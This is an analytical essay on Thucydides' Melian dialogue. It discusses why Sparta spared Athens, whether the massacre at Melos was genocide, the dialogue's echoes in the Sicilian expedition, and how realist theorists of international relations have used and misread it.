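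The Athenians finally sent Theramenes and nine others to Sparta with full powers to make peace. At an assembly of Sparta's allies, the Corinthians and Thebans, with support from many other Greeks, opposed any treaty and called for the destruction of Athens. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the worst dangers Greece had faced, meaning the Persian invasions.

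The Athenians had to demolish the Long Walls and the walls of Piraeus, give up all but twelve ships, take back their exiles, and follow Sparta in war by land and sea. They kept their lives, their land and their city.

Plutarch tells a more colourful version. He writes that, according to some people, the allies debated selling the Athenians into slavery, and a Theban named Erianthus proposed razing the city and leaving the land to sheep. Then a man sang a chorus from Euripides' *Electra* at a banquet, and the commanders were so moved that they thought it cruel to destroy a city that produced such poets. Xenophon mentions nothing like the song, so it is a poor explanation for why Athens was spared. Erianthus's role is more believable, since Van Wijk (2021) notes that the victory monument at Delphi named a Boeotian admiral who could be the man behind the proposal.

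### Why did Sparta refuse?

The Spartans said they spared Athens out of gratitude, but they also had an interest in its survival. Polyaenus, in *Stratagems*, a collection of military tricks from the second century AD, says that Lysander argued against destroying the city because this would make its neighbour Thebes stronger and more dangerous to Sparta. He added that tyrants loyal to Sparta, if they ruled Athens, could watch the Thebans from close by.

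Polyaenus wrote more than five hundred years later, but what Sparta did next fits his account that it spared Athens as a check on Thebes. Lysander set up an oligarchy of thirty men in Athens and put a garrison on the Acropolis. Xenophon does not mention this motive, but his silence is weak evidence against it. He reports what the Spartans said in front of their allies, and they could hardly have told the Thebans about it.

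The fate of Plataea is stronger evidence that self-interest mattered. Its people had also cited their service against the Persians, and with good reason, since the Greeks had won their decisive land battle beside the town. But in 427 Sparta wanted to please Thebes, and the appeal failed. By 404 the Spartans needed Thebes less and had more cause to fear it, and the same argument succeeded for Athens.

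Gratitude may still have had some influence. The allies said they were fighting to free the Greeks, and enslaving the most famous Greek city would have contradicted that aim. Athens was also much larger than Plataea or Melos, so destroying it would have been harder to carry out and to justify. Most likely, Sparta spared Athens out of self-interest and used the city's service in the Persian Wars as a respectable reason.

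If Sparta did want a counterweight, the plan soon failed. *Chronological overview of Athenoboiotian relations* records that Thebes helped exiled Athenian democrats against the Spartan-backed oligarchy in 404/3, and that Athens and the Boeotians were allied against Sparta by 395. Theban envoys asking for that alliance blamed the proposal to destroy Athens on one man. Van Wijk thinks they were probably exaggerating, though the leadership at Thebes had changed by then.

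Sparta's decision to spare Athens is consistent with the law at 5.105 that the strong rule wherever they can, because Sparta did take control of the city, but it also shows how much a victor could choose to leave intact. The Athenian envoys had been right, at least about their own city, that Sparta was not cruel to a defeated power. Sparta's stated reason for letting Athens survive was its part in beating the Persians, which the envoys had set aside twelve years earlier, at 5.89, as an argument nobody would believe.

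### Was it genocide?

Greek custom gave the victor wide rights over a captured city, including the right to enslave its people. *Athens and Melos* therefore identifies the crime as the killing of men who had surrendered to the victor's mercy. In Thucydides, the Plataeans say that Greek law forbids killing such people (3.58), but they were pleading for their own lives and may have overstated the rule.

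Captors often ignored any such rule. Schwartz cites the historian Pierre Ducrey, who counted 100 cities that fell after resisting to the end. The captors enslaved the population in 59 of them, and in 25 of those they killed the men first. The Greeks called this kind of destruction *andrapodismos*, from a word for slaves, whether or not the captors killed the men. Schwartz reserves "genocidal" for the rarer cases in which the captors killed everyone, and groups Melos with the enslavements.

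The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as such, "in whole or in part", so not everyone in the group has to die. *Athens and Melos* argues that the massacre clearly fits this definition, because the Melian city-state was a national group and Athens meant to destroy it. The listed acts include killing members of the group and forcibly moving its children to another group, so selling the Melian children might count as well.

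Noé agrees that Melos fits a loose reading of the definition, but he is unsure about the Athenians' intent, their planning and whether they saw the Melians as the kind of group the definition covers. He finds no ethnic or national motive and no plan beyond the siege, and he prefers to call the killings war crimes.

The lack of a plan is a weak objection. The Athenians killed these men after taking them prisoner, not in the heat of an assault, and they sold the men's families and gave their land to settlers. It is hard to see what they intended if not the end of Melos as a community. The words "as such" are more difficult. Athens would have let the Melians live as a people if they had submitted, so it was punishing resistance rather than trying to rid the Aegean of Melians. But it killed the men without asking which of them had chosen to resist, and most had never had a say.

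It is also doubtful whether a city-state counts as a national group, and the Convention does not protect political groups. Melos was a state, but its people also shared a common descent, their own cults and a long history. If such a community counts as a nation, there is a good case for calling its destruction genocide, but readers who see Melos as one Dorian city among many, which Athens destroyed for political reasons, will probably agree with Noé.

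## Did Thucydides mean the dialogue as a prelude to the defeat in Sicily?

Many readers think Thucydides showed his judgment of the massacre at Melos through what he put next, though he never calls it a crime or a mistake. He reports it briefly and goes straight on to Athens' plan to conquer Sicily, which he says meant a war almost as big as the one against Sparta and its allies (6.1). If he meant the two passages to go together, the Athenian envoys' lecture to the Melians on hope introduces a story in which Athens itself hopes for too much.

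### The expedition

Egesta, an Athenian ally in western Sicily, asked Athens for help against its neighbour Selinus. Athenian envoys went to investigate and returned in the spring of 415 with sixty talents of silver and a false report that Egesta had plenty more. The assembly voted to send sixty ships under the generals Alcibiades, Nicias and Lamachus.

Nicias believed the real aim was to conquer the whole island, including Syracuse, its strongest city. Five days later he tried to change the assembly's mind. When that failed, he tried to discourage the Athenians by telling them they would need at least a hundred triremes and 5,000 hoplites. They gladly agreed, and thought the expedition was now perfectly safe.

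| Force | Ships | Hoplites |
|---|---|---|
| Melos, 416 | 38 | about 2,700 |
| Sicily, first fleet, 415 | 134 | 5,100 |
| Sicily, reinforcements, 413 | about 73 | about 5,000 |

Soon after the fleet arrived, Athens recalled Alcibiades to face trial for sacrilege. He escaped to Sparta and advised the Spartans to help Syracuse. Lamachus died in the fighting. Nicias had almost finished walling Syracuse in when the Spartan general Gylippus reached the city in 414 and saved it. Athenian reinforcements could not regain the advantage, and in 413 the Syracusans and their allies defeated the Athenian fleet in the city's harbour.

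The survivors tried to escape overland. In Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, they numbered at least forty thousand. Demosthenes, who had brought the reinforcements, surrendered with 6,000 men after the Syracusans promised that none of them would die by violence, imprisonment or lack of food. Nicias gave himself up a few days later, while the enemy were slaughtering his men in a river.

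The Syracusans killed both generals, against Gylippus' wishes, and put at least 7,000 prisoners into open stone quarries. Each man got half a pint of water and a pint of grain a day, and the dead lay in heaps among the living. After about seventy days the Syracusans sold everyone except the Athenians and the Greeks from Sicily and Italy who had joined them. Thucydides writes that few of the many who went out returned home.

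### What the passages have in common

Several passages in the Sicilian books recall the dialogue, some of them in the same Greek words.

| At Melos | In the Sicilian story | Shared language |
|---|---|---|
| The envoys say hope ruins people who stake everything on it (5.103) | The Athenians sail in good hope of coming home safe (6.24) | *elpis*, hope |
| The envoys say the Melians treat the future and the unseen as if they were already there (5.113) | Nicias says he could not talk the Athenians out of risking what they have for the unseen and the future (6.9) | *aphane*, unseen things, and *mellonta*, future things |
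| The envoys mock people who turn to prophecy and oracles (5.103) | The Athenians are furious with the prophets and oracle-mongers who made them hope to take Sicily (8.1) | words for prophecy, oracles and hope |
| The Melians trust the gods because they are righteous men (5.104) | Nicias tells his beaten army to hope for the gods' pity (7.77) | similar argument, different words |

The parallel with oracles is probably the best of these, because it involves events as well as words. After a failed attack on Epipolae, the high ground above the city, and the arrival of fresh enemy troops, the Athenian generals had agreed to leave, but then the moon was eclipsed. The soothsayers prescribed a wait of 27 days, and Nicias refused even to discuss leaving before then. The delay gave the Syracusans time to trap the fleet. Nicias's trust in the soothsayers closely resembles the behaviour that the envoys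 had mocked at Melos.

Nicias changes most between the start and the end of the story. At 6.13 he asks the older citizens not to fall fatally in love with what is absent. At 6.24 Thucydides says that *eros*, passionate desire, came over everyone, and he uses the same Greek word for "absent" to describe the sights the young men longed for. By 7.77 Nicias has little left to offer except hope. He tells the retreating army that he has lived a pious and just life and is still hopeful, and that the gods should now pity them instead of envying them.

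Nicias sounds like the Melians here, but he knows he is leading an invading army. He adds that other men have attacked their neighbours before, doing "what men will do", and have not suffered more than they could bear. That is close to the Athenian envoys' excuse at 5.105. He then offered to repay what Syracuse had spent on the war if it let his men go, with one Athenian as hostage for each talent. The Syracusans refused, as Athens had refused the Melians' offer of neutrality.

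Thucydides himself points out the reversal. He compares the retreating army to the population of a starved-out city and writes that the Athenians had come to enslave others and were leaving in fear of being enslaved themselves (7.75).

Single words shared by the Melian and Sicilian passages should be treated with some caution as evidence of a link. The classicist Fulkerson, in *The Dangerous Qualities of Hope in Thucydides*, counts about 150 uses of *elpis* (hope) and related words in the *History*, so a few would fall near Melos and Sicily by chance. *Elpis* can also mean a sober expectation. She relies instead on clusters of these words in the debate over Mytilene, the Melian dialogue and the Sicilian expedition. In the Mytilene debate, Diodotus says that desire leads and hope follows (3.45). The Athenians feel both at 6.24, a passage that is closer to Diodotus' speech than to anything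 said at Melos.

When the Athenians sailed for Sicily in 415, they had not simply forgotten their own advice to the Melians. Their envoys had said that people with plenty in reserve could indulge in hope, and Athens then had plenty. By the last battle in the harbour it no longer did, and Nicias told the crews that there were no more ships like theirs in the docks at home (7.64). Even so, Athens fought on for nine years after the disaster. Melos had no such margin for failure, so its gamble was less like the Athenian one in Sicily than the echoes between the two episodes suggest.

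### Cornford's tragedy of Athens

The Cambridge classicist Cornford (1907) made the best-known argument for a design in *Thucydides Mythistoricus*. He thought Thucydides had shaped the war, perhaps half unconsciously, like a tragedy by Aeschylus. In this pattern, a great power is tempted by luck, misled by hope and made insolent by success, and it ruins itself by reaching for too much. Athens had its luck at Pylos in 425, when an almost accidental landing led to the capture of Spartan soldiers and an offer of peace. The Athenians turned the offer down because they wanted more.

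Cornford took up Dionysius' complaint that the Athenian envoys at Melos talked like barbarian kings, but thought Thucydides had intended the resemblance. In Herodotus' history of the Persian Wars, King Xerxes ignores his cautious uncle Artabanus, listens to the ambitious Mardonius and invades Greece. Cornford compared Nicias to Artabanus, Alcibiades to Mardonius, and the Athenian people to Xerxes. In his reading, Athens was attempting in Sicily the kind of conquest it was proud of having stopped at Salamis.

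*Thucydides the Dramatist*, a 1907 review in The Spectator, objects to the book's title but accepts most of its argument. The reviewer felt that every arrogant word at Melos carried an omen of retribution. The review also explains the most doubtful part of the theory, that Greeks of the time regarded Hope, Desire and Fortune as real beings that could intervene in human affairs.

Thucydides' narrative does not need supernatural agents. In *투퀴디데스의 『역사』에서의 운(tychē)*, an article on fortune in the *History*, the Korean philosopher 전 (2026) argues that luck in Thucydides is only what people can't foresee or control. Good luck at Pylos made the Athenians arrogant and fed their empty hopes, which is a natural process. For 전, the tragedy is that human nature keeps the same weaknesses, so the same pattern keeps returning. Colin Macleod's later essays on Thucydides and tragedy likewise keep the reversals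 and suffering without relying on supernatural agents.

The political scientists Bedford and Workman stay closer to Cornford in *The tragic reading of the Thucydidean tragedy* (2001). They treat Melos and Sicily as the culmination of Athenian excess, and the defeat as retribution from Nemesis, the goddess who punished those who overstepped their limits. They use this to argue against the realist reading. But Thucydides never mentions Nemesis in connection with Sicily, and Fulkerson points out that he does not use the word *hubris* there either.

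Liebeschuetz (1968), in *The Structure and Function of the Melian Dialogue*, suggests a way round this. An ordinary Greek reader who knew Sophocles' plays would expect a man who sneers at oracles to come to ruin, whether or not Thucydides believed in oracles himself. That is plausible, but such a reader's expectations do not show what Thucydides thought had caused the defeat.

Pylos is also a problem for readers who want Melos at the centre of the tragedy. When the Athenians lose their fleet at Syracuse, Thucydides points out a reversal, but he compares the loss with Pylos rather than Melos. He says that the Athenians suffered almost what they had done to the Spartans at Pylos (7.71).

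People who call Melos a prelude to Sicily may mean that the massacre helped cause the defeat, that the same state of mind led to both, or only that Thucydides put the two together for irony. These claims need different evidence, and one can accept the irony without accepting either causal claim.

### Did Melos help to cause the defeat?

There is very little evidence that Thucydides meant the dialogue as a prelude to the defeat in Sicily. He does not say that the gods punished Athens. Nicias allows that some god may have resented the expedition, but he means the attack on Sicily, not the one on Melos.

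The massacre on Melos, a Spartan colony, could have brought Sparta into the war, but Thucydides does not include it among Sparta's reasons. At 7.18 he says the Spartans felt justified in fighting Athens again because of Athenian raids from Pylos, attacks on the Peloponnesian coast and Athens' refusal to go to arbitration.

What happened at Melos could also have made the Syracusans fight harder. Before the last sea battle, Gylippus and the Syracusan generals told their men that the Athenians had meant to inflict the worst on the men and the greatest dishonour on the women and children (7.68). This fits both Melos and Scione, but they named neither. A year earlier, though, the Syracusans had been discussing terms with Nicias when he seemed about to complete his wall (6.103). If they were thinking of Melos then, it did not stop them from considering surrender.

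### Was it the same state of mind?

The envoys at Melos were more realistic than the assembly of 415. They knew how weak the island was, kept telling the Melians to look at the facts, and correctly predicted that Sparta would not come to help and that Melos would fall. The assembly believed a false report about money, knew little about Sicily and was carried away by enthusiasm. If the fault in 415 was wishful thinking, the Melians are a closer parallel to the assembly than the envoys are.

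The dialogue has better links to the Sicilian expedition than mood. Liebeschuetz notes that the envoys' contempt for Sparta (5.109) returns in Nicias' warning that unexpected success against the Spartans has made the Athenians despise them and aim at Sicily (6.11). Alcibiades also argues much as the envoys do. They say that an independent island makes Athens look weak, so taking it will make the empire safer (5.97). He tells the assembly that "we cannot fix the exact point at which our empire shall stop", because a city that stops ruling others may end up under someone else's rule (6.18).

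This is the best support for reading the dialogue as a study of overreach. If every independent neighbour is a danger, each conquest brings new neighbours and so a reason for another conquest. The envoys had a rough limit in mind, since they worried much more about islanders within reach of their navy than about mainland cities. But their argument gave them no reason to stop there once the navy could reach further. Nicias proposed a different limit, the open sea between Greece and Sicily, and asked the Athenians to let the Sicilians settle their own quarrels.

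In the envoys' terms, Athens had also gone from fighting the weak at Melos to fighting something close to an equal in Sicily. Thucydides says that Sicily's large cities were the first Athens had fought that were like itself, with democracies, ships and cavalry, and that Athens could neither divide them nor crush them by superior force (7.55).

Thucydides gives his own explanation of the defeat at 2.65, where he looks ahead from the death of Pericles in 429. He says that Pericles had told the Athenians to look after their navy and not to add to the empire during the war, and that they did the opposite. He counts the years of the peace as part of the war, so the Athenians went against this advice at Melos as well as in Sicily, though the attack on Melos put Athens in no danger.

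Thucydides calls the Sicilian expedition a blunder, but says it failed less because Athens had misjudged its enemies than because the people at home did not support it properly after it left. He says politicians were too busy intriguing against each other for the leadership of the people. Bedford and Workman quote this passage as evidence of Athenian excess, but their quotation ends at the words "the Sicilian expedition", just before Thucydides explains the failure.

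His explanation is a little odd, because Athens did send a second force almost as large as the first. He may be thinking of the recall of Alcibiades, since he says at 6.15 that the Athenians harmed their city by taking its affairs out of Alcibiades' hands. In any case, he evidently thought that better politics might have prevented the disaster, which is hard to reconcile with reading his history as a tragedy in which excess must lead to ruin.

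So the claim about a shared state of mind is partly right. Thucydides blames desire, hope and ignorance for the decision to sail, and the reasoning at Melos could easily lead a city to attack Sicily. But he blames the defeat itself mostly on a cause that played no part in the conquest of Melos.

### Irony without comment

One objection to the claim about irony is that chronology may explain why Melos comes just before Sicily. Thucydides tells the war by summers and winters, and the massacre and the first plans for Sicily belong to the same winter, so he could hardly have put them far apart. Later editors divided the *History* into books, so he also didn't choose to end book 5 with the massacre and begin book 6 with Sicily.

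Removing the division, though, brings the two events closer together on the page. And while Thucydides followed the order of events, he chose how much to write about each one. He reports the killing of the men of Scione, which was at least as harsh as what happened at Melos, in a single sentence (5.32). He gives the small island of Melos twenty-nine chapters of talk, most of it about hope, danger and the future, and places them just before a disaster his first readers already knew about. That is hard to explain as mere record-keeping, at least if he wrote or revised the dialogue after 413.

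Some readers take Thucydides' silence to mean that he did not disapprove. Connor (1984), in *Thucydides*, quotes the classicist Ben Perry, who thought that the dialogue was mainly about the Melians' folly, not the Athenians' cruelty, and that readers miss this because they dislike imperial ruthlessness. Perry had a point, since the Athenian envoys were right about Sparta and the siege. But Thucydides could have thought the Melians foolish and also expected his readers to notice that the Athenians were about to be foolish too.

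Connor found his own answer in March 1968, when he read a report by the journalist Jonathan Schell on the destruction in Vietnam. Schell wrote that he did not want to judge the soldiers, only to record what he had seen, and Connor thought the effect resembled that of Thucydides. He also recalled the historian Friedrich Meinecke's remark that an implied judgment can move a reader more than a stated one.

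Thucydides uses this method elsewhere in book 5, leaving the reader to compare promises with results. Connor points to the treaties Thucydides copies out there, which the cities swear to keep for fifty or a hundred years, while the surrounding narrative shows them breaking the terms almost at once. The Peace of Nicias opens by guaranteeing everyone access to the shared Greek sanctuaries, and soon afterwards Sparta is shut out of the Olympic games.

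Thucydides also says elsewhere when something appalled him. In 413 Athens sent home some Thracian mercenaries who had arrived too late to sail with Demosthenes. On the way they attacked the small town of Mycalessus and killed everyone they found, including the boys in a school. Thucydides calls this as pitiable as anything in the war (7.30). He says nothing like it about Melos, so we can't be sure how strongly he condemned the massacre there, and readers who find a clear moral verdict in his account have partly supplied it themselves.

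Of the three claims, only the one about irony holds up fully. Thucydides very probably wanted readers to remember the envoys' warning about hope when they read about the fleet leaving for Sicily. He gives no sign of thinking that Athens lost there because of what it had done to Melos.

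## Is the dialogue a statement of realism in international relations?

The Athenian envoys at Melos argue much as modern realists do, but Thucydides did not necessarily agree with them. Many realists regard him as the founder of their tradition, though the passages that the leading twentieth-century realists are best known for citing come from his account of how the war began. It is politicians and journalists who keep returning to the sentence at 5.89.

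### From Hobbes to the twentieth-century realists

At 1.23 Thucydides says that the "truest cause" of the war, and the one people mentioned least, was the growth of Athenian power, which frightened the Spartans and forced them to fight. He then describes the public quarrels over the cities of Corcyra and Potidaea. Hobbes praised this way of explaining a war in the essay he printed with his 1629 translation. He wrote that every war needs a pretext, which is always some injury, real or pretended. He added that a historian can only infer the inward motive, which may be envy of another state's greatness or fear of harm to come.

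In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people without a government attack each other for gain, safety and reputation. These motives resemble the interest, fear and honour that Athenian speakers at Sparta give as their reasons for keeping an empire (1.75–76). Hobbes wrote little about relations between states, but later realists applied his account to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* points out that Hobbes did not propose a world government. He thought citizens could live fairly safely inside states that were always ready to fight each other, and that reason recommended peace.

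Realism became an academic school in the 1930s and 1940s, as the League of Nations failed to prevent another world war. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that powerful states present their own interests as universal principles. The Athenian envoys at Melos are unusual in that they do not do this.

Hans Morgenthau turned realism into a general theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). His best-known reference to Thucydides is to the Corinthians' remark that identity of interests is the surest bond between states or individuals (1.124). Lebow (2024), in *What is Classical Realism?*, notes that Morgenthau seldom referred to Thucydides and named Nietzsche and the sociologist Max Weber as his most direct influences. Lebow adds that scholars often invent a tradition after the fact to give a research programme more standing.

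The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz relied on Thucydides 1.23. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", which trace it to human nature, the internal organisation of states, or the international system. Johnson-Bagby writes in *The Use and Abuse of Thucydides in International Relations* (1994) that Waltz found the third image expressed in Thucydides.

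Robert Gilpin also started from 1.23. In a 1988 article he credited Thucydides with a theory of *hegemonic war*, a war that decides which state will dominate a whole system. In this theory, one state dominates at first, another grows faster, their allies gather into two camps, and a small crisis sets off a large war. Gilpin thought Thucydides expected this to recur because interest, pride and above all fear always drive people.

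| Passage | Speaker | Claim | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | Thucydides himself | Athens' growing power frightened Sparta into war | Waltz and Gilpin |
| 1.75–76 | Athenians at Sparta | Fear, honour and interest led Athens to keep its empire | Gilpin, in substance |
| 1.124 | Corinthians | Shared interest is the surest bond | Morgenthau |
| 5.89 | Athenian envoys at Melos | Justice is in question only under equal compulsion | Reference works, journalists and politicians |
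| 5.105 | Athenian envoys at Melos | Gods and men rule wherever they can | General accounts of realism |

The text also reached soldiers. Morley's *Thucydides' Legacy in Grand Strategy* describes how the US Naval War College put Thucydides into the first seminar of its new curriculum in the mid-1970s, which dismayed some students who had never heard of him. Generals, theorists and journalists now cite him as an authority, above all for the idea that might makes right.

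### Human nature or the lack of a ruler?

Realists disagree about why states compete for power. Morgenthau, the most influential of the classical realists, traced the struggle to a human desire to dominate, which he thought was universal. He did not conclude that states may do whatever they like. He wanted statesmen to judge policies by their likely consequences, and wrote that a man who was nothing but "political man" would be a beast, and one who was nothing but "moral man" a fool.

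Waltz set human nature aside in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the main work of structural realism, also called neorealism. He compared states to firms in a market. States want to survive, and since nobody will rescue them, each has to look after itself. Whatever their ideology or form of government, states therefore watch how power is distributed and distrust bargains that might leave them dependent on others. On this view, a world of fairly peaceful states could still be dangerous, because none could be sure the others would stay peaceful.

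The Athenian envoys claim at 5.105 that people by nature rule wherever they can, which is close to Morgenthau's premise. They apply this law to gods as well, who presumably don't worry about survival. Their argument about how Athens would look if it left Melos alone (5.95–99) sounds more like Waltz. However, Waltz's theory is about independent states, and the danger the envoys describe comes mainly from people Athens already rules.

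A third version, offensive realism, fits the envoys better. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who developed it, agrees with Waltz that the lack of a world government drives competition, but argues that great powers therefore try to gain as much power as they can, because only dominance makes them safe. The envoys say much the same when they tell the Melians that conquest will make the empire safer as well as larger.

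The Stanford Encyclopedia entry finds a structural argument in 5.89. It takes "equal compulsion" to mean being subject to a common law and lawgiver. On this reading, the envoys are saying that there can be no justice between states because no government stands above them. The political philosopher W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, who wrote the entry, had already proposed this reading in an article discussed below. It would make the envoys structural realists in the full sense, but the Greek does not support it. The sentence contrasts equals with unequals, not people who have a ruler with people who have none. Two equally strong cities could constrain each other without any authority above them, and Athens and Sparta had sworn a treaty on roughly that basis.

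The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes the claim at 5.97 that independent states survive when they are powerful, and treats it as the envoys' own account of a world without government. In the dialogue, the envoys are telling the Melians what Athens' subjects believe. They may well agree, but they don't say so.

### The best case for the realist reading

Realists can point out that other speakers in the *History* share the envoys' view. The Athenians who speak at Sparta in 432 say that the weaker have always been subject to the stronger, and that no one who could gain something by force has ever held back for the sake of justice (1.76). Hermocrates of Syracuse, an enemy of Athens, thinks it natural to rule those who give way. Thucydides himself also explains the war in terms of power and fear. He therefore seems to have thought the envoys' view widespread and at least partly right.

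The Athenian envoys also predicted correctly that Sparta would not come, that Melos would fall, and that the mainland cities would be slow to act.

No one in the dialogue refutes the Athenians, either. The Melians call Athens unjust, but they never name a strong city that left a weak one alone because justice required it. Most of their better arguments are about Athenian or Spartan interest. Even Diodotus, who saved the people of Mytilene, told the assembly to consider advantage rather than guilt.

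This is a good case, but Sparta's failure to help Melos also fits theories other than the envoys' view that the Spartans identify justice with their own interest. The Spartans already felt guilty about breaking a treaty at the start of the war (7.18), and may have hesitated to break another. If that was part of the reason, the envoys correctly predicted what the Spartans would do but misunderstood why.

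The missing refutation proves even less, because the Athenian envoys had refused to discuss justice and threatened to end the talks if the Melians persisted. Korab-Karpowicz (2006) admits in *How International Relations Theorists Can Benefit by Reading Thucydides* that realism won through the Athenian army, "if not by the strength of arguments".

### Inevitable or only useful?

The American philosopher Michael Walzer opens *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) with a chapter against realism, much of which is about Melos. He observes that "necessary" can mean either inevitable or indispensable. The envoys at Melos speak as though Athens could not help expanding. Nobody could have said that in the Athenian assembly, because the citizens there were deciding what to do. A supporter of the expedition would have had to argue that taking Melos was indispensable to the empire, which is a claim about risks.

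Opponents could then have asked whether conquering the island would really make revolts less likely, whether some other policy would work as well, and whether Athens needed to keep its empire in its present form. The citizens could have voted either way. Over Mytilene, they voted for a massacre and changed their minds the next day. Walzer concludes that such decisions look inevitable only in hindsight.

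He relies on Plutarch's story that Alcibiades spoke for the decree, which is weak evidence, and Thucydides reports no debate in Athens about Melos. But the argument doesn't depend on the story, because somebody in Athens decided to send 38 ships and could have decided not to.

Walzer also answers Hobbes, who thought moral words have no fixed meaning without a sovereign, so that one man calls cruelty what another calls justice. The debate over Mytilene looks like an example, since many Athenians thought their decree cruel and Cleon called it just. Walzer replies that both sides meant the same thing by "cruel". They agreed it would be cruel to kill people who had taken no part in the revolt, so Cleon had to argue that the whole population had joined in, a factual claim his opponents could dispute.

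Walzer adds that generals abuse the language of strategy just as freely. A frightened commander can call running away a planned redeployment, yet nobody concludes that the word "retreat" is meaningless. Walzer imagines one of the Athenian commanders telling the other to skip the fine talk about surprise and concentrating their forces, because he only wants a quick victory so he can go home and be famous. People who think themselves hard-headed tend to distrust moral language but accept strategic language, and Walzer sees no good reason for the difference.

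Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* (2012) replies that Walzer misrepresents the tradition as moral atheism. Hendrickson argues that realists recognise that war has a moral side, and that they put the security and independence of the state first because these protect its citizens. This is a fair description of Morgenthau, but it does not defend the Athenian envoys. A realist who values the independence of states for the sake of the people in them has a reason to object to the conquest of Melos.

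Another realist reply is that free choices can still follow a pattern. A shopkeeper may sell everything below cost, but he will soon be out of business, and Waltz thinks competition disciplines states in a similar way. This is the better answer to Walzer because it leaves the assembly free to choose and still explains why cities often behave alike. But it works only where the wrong choice is dangerous, and Athens had lived with an independent Melos for some sixty years and had built its empire in that time.

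### What do the realists leave out?

In the late 1980s other scholars began to complain that realists quoted Thucydides selectively. Daniel Garst argued in 1989 that neorealists treat power as a stock of ships, men and money, while Thucydides shows that Athenian power also depended on political conventions and on persuading people. Laurie Johnson Bagby argued more broadly in 1994 that realists quote lines from the speeches as if Thucydides were speaking, and overlook the attention he gives to the character of cities and the quality of their leaders. In Bedford and Workman's summary of her view, realism leads its followers to underrate wise leadership.

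The complaint about speeches is sound, because only one of the five passages in the table above, 1.23, is in Thucydides' own voice. Realists can add 3.82, where he says, after describing a civil war at Corcyra, that such things will keep happening as long as human nature stays the same. But in the same passage he says that cities and individuals have better intentions in peace and prosperity, and that war, by making daily needs harder to meet, makes most people's tempers as harsh as their circumstances. If he is right, human nature does not produce the same conduct everywhere, contrary to what the envoys' law requires.

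Richard Ned Lebow, an American scholar who sides with classical realism, argues that for Thucydides the war produced anarchy, whereas structural realists think anarchy produces war. Greek cities shared customs about oaths, suppliants, allies and fair speech. In Lebow's view, these customs had no basis in nature, but people needed them, and the *History* shows what happened as they broke down.

Lebow applies the same idea to the Athenian empire. The Greeks distinguished *hegemonia*, leadership that others accept, from *arche*, control. In 431 Pericles told the Athenians that they made friends by doing favours (2.40). Cleon later called the empire a tyranny, and at Melos the envoys divided the world into rulers and subjects. Lebow argues that as Athens gave up persuasion, it had to keep demonstrating its strength and therefore keep expanding, until it tried to conquer Sicily. He concludes that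 a state that defines its interest without regard to justice will eventually harm itself. Self-restraint also matters more for a powerful state, because others can restrain a weak one.

Lebow's contrast between a generous early Athens and a brutal later one is too neat. Pericles told the Athenians that their empire was like a tyranny, perhaps wrong to take but certainly dangerous to let go (2.63). Athens had also been forcing disobedient allies to submit since the 460s at the latest. A realist could add that the subjects did not revolt in large numbers until Athens had lost its fleet, which suggests that they cared more about its strength than about how it treated them. Still, Lebow explains why Athens had resentment to fear, which the envoys' theory does not. If everyone already accepted that the strong rule where they can, there would have been little resentment.

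Peter Ahrensdorf, in a 1997 criticism, conceded more to the realists. He thought Thucydides largely accepted their account of how states behave but doubted that people could live by it, because they go on hoping for justice and for help from the gods. The Athenian envoys, for example, told the Melians to forget about oracles, but a year later the Athenians panicked over damaged statues of Hermes and recalled one of their best generals to face trial for sacrilege. Morgenthau could have agreed with much of this, since he thought real policy was rarely rational. But it is a problem for anyone who recommends the envoys' way of thinking as practical.

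In *Thucydides and the Ancient Simplicity* (1998), the classicist Gregory Crane blamed Thucydides, rather than his readers, for laying the foundations of realism. Crane argued that Thucydides did this by building a powerful account of events that drew attention to some forces and away from others. Welch (2003), in *Why International Relations theorists should stop reading Thucydides*, finds this puzzling and asks how modern readers manage to find so much in the text if Thucydides left it out.

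Thucydides does not mention that Athens had assessed Melos for tribute or that Melians had given money to Sparta, facts known only from inscriptions. Crane suggests that including them would make the quarrel look more like a dispute between enemies with grievances and less like a pure case of strength against weakness.

### Should theorists stop reading him?

David Welch, a Canadian political scientist, did not mean his title literally, since he thinks every educated person should read Thucydides. He wants theorists to stop competing for an ancient author's approval, and he admits to having misused Thucydides himself. To show how easily readers find their own ideas in a text, he quotes a parody that turns *Winnie-the-Pooh* into a Marxist exposure of inherited wealth.

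His best example is 1.23, the passage structural realists depend on most. Thucydides says there that fear of Athenian power drove Sparta to war, but he names no source, and the speeches he reports at Sparta suggest a different cause. King Archidamus advises the Spartans to wait and prepare, which would be poor advice if Athens's advantage were growing every year. Sthenelaidas, the official who wins the vote, talks mostly about the wrongs Athens has done to Sparta's allies, about honour and about the gods, and mentions the growth of Athens almost as an afterthought. The historian Donald Kagan doubted that Athenian power was growing at all in those years.

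Hobbes would answer that speakers give pretexts and historians look for motives. Welch objects that someone free to discount everything the actors said can attribute any motive to them. His objection also applies to some modern realists. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, for example, wrote that nationalism, ideology, revenge and the protection of kinsmen are all varieties of power, a definition under which no war could count as evidence against realism.

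Welch slightly overstates his case here. Thucydides was an adult when the war began and knew many of the people involved, so his opinion about Spartan fear deserves some weight even without a named witness. He was also right that people seldom announce that they are afraid. But 1.23 is a well-informed judgement about one war. It cannot establish a rule for all wars, and it does not address whether strong states may do as they like with weak ones.

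Korab-Karpowicz answered Welch in 2006. He agrees that the *History* contains no explicit theory but thinks readers can infer one that differs from both the envoys' and the Melians' views. He describes the Melians as brave and decent but without a workable plan. He contrasts them with Pericles, who also thought it better to fight than to submit but insisted on a strategy based on real resources (2.61–62). The envoys have the resources, but they go beyond describing how states behave and recommend domination as a policy. That policy has no natural limit, because each gain makes another look possible. Korab-Karpowicz considers Thucydides a moderate realist of Morgenthau's kind, who takes power seriously and still judges people morally.

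This is a sensible position, and probably close to what most specialists now think, but it does not really answer Welch's objection, because a scholar with moderate views has found those views in Thucydides, who hardly ever states his own. Some of the scholar's evidence is also weak. He calls the destruction of Melos an error partly because it did not change the course of a war that Athens lost, but the same would be true of many reasonable decisions in a lost war.

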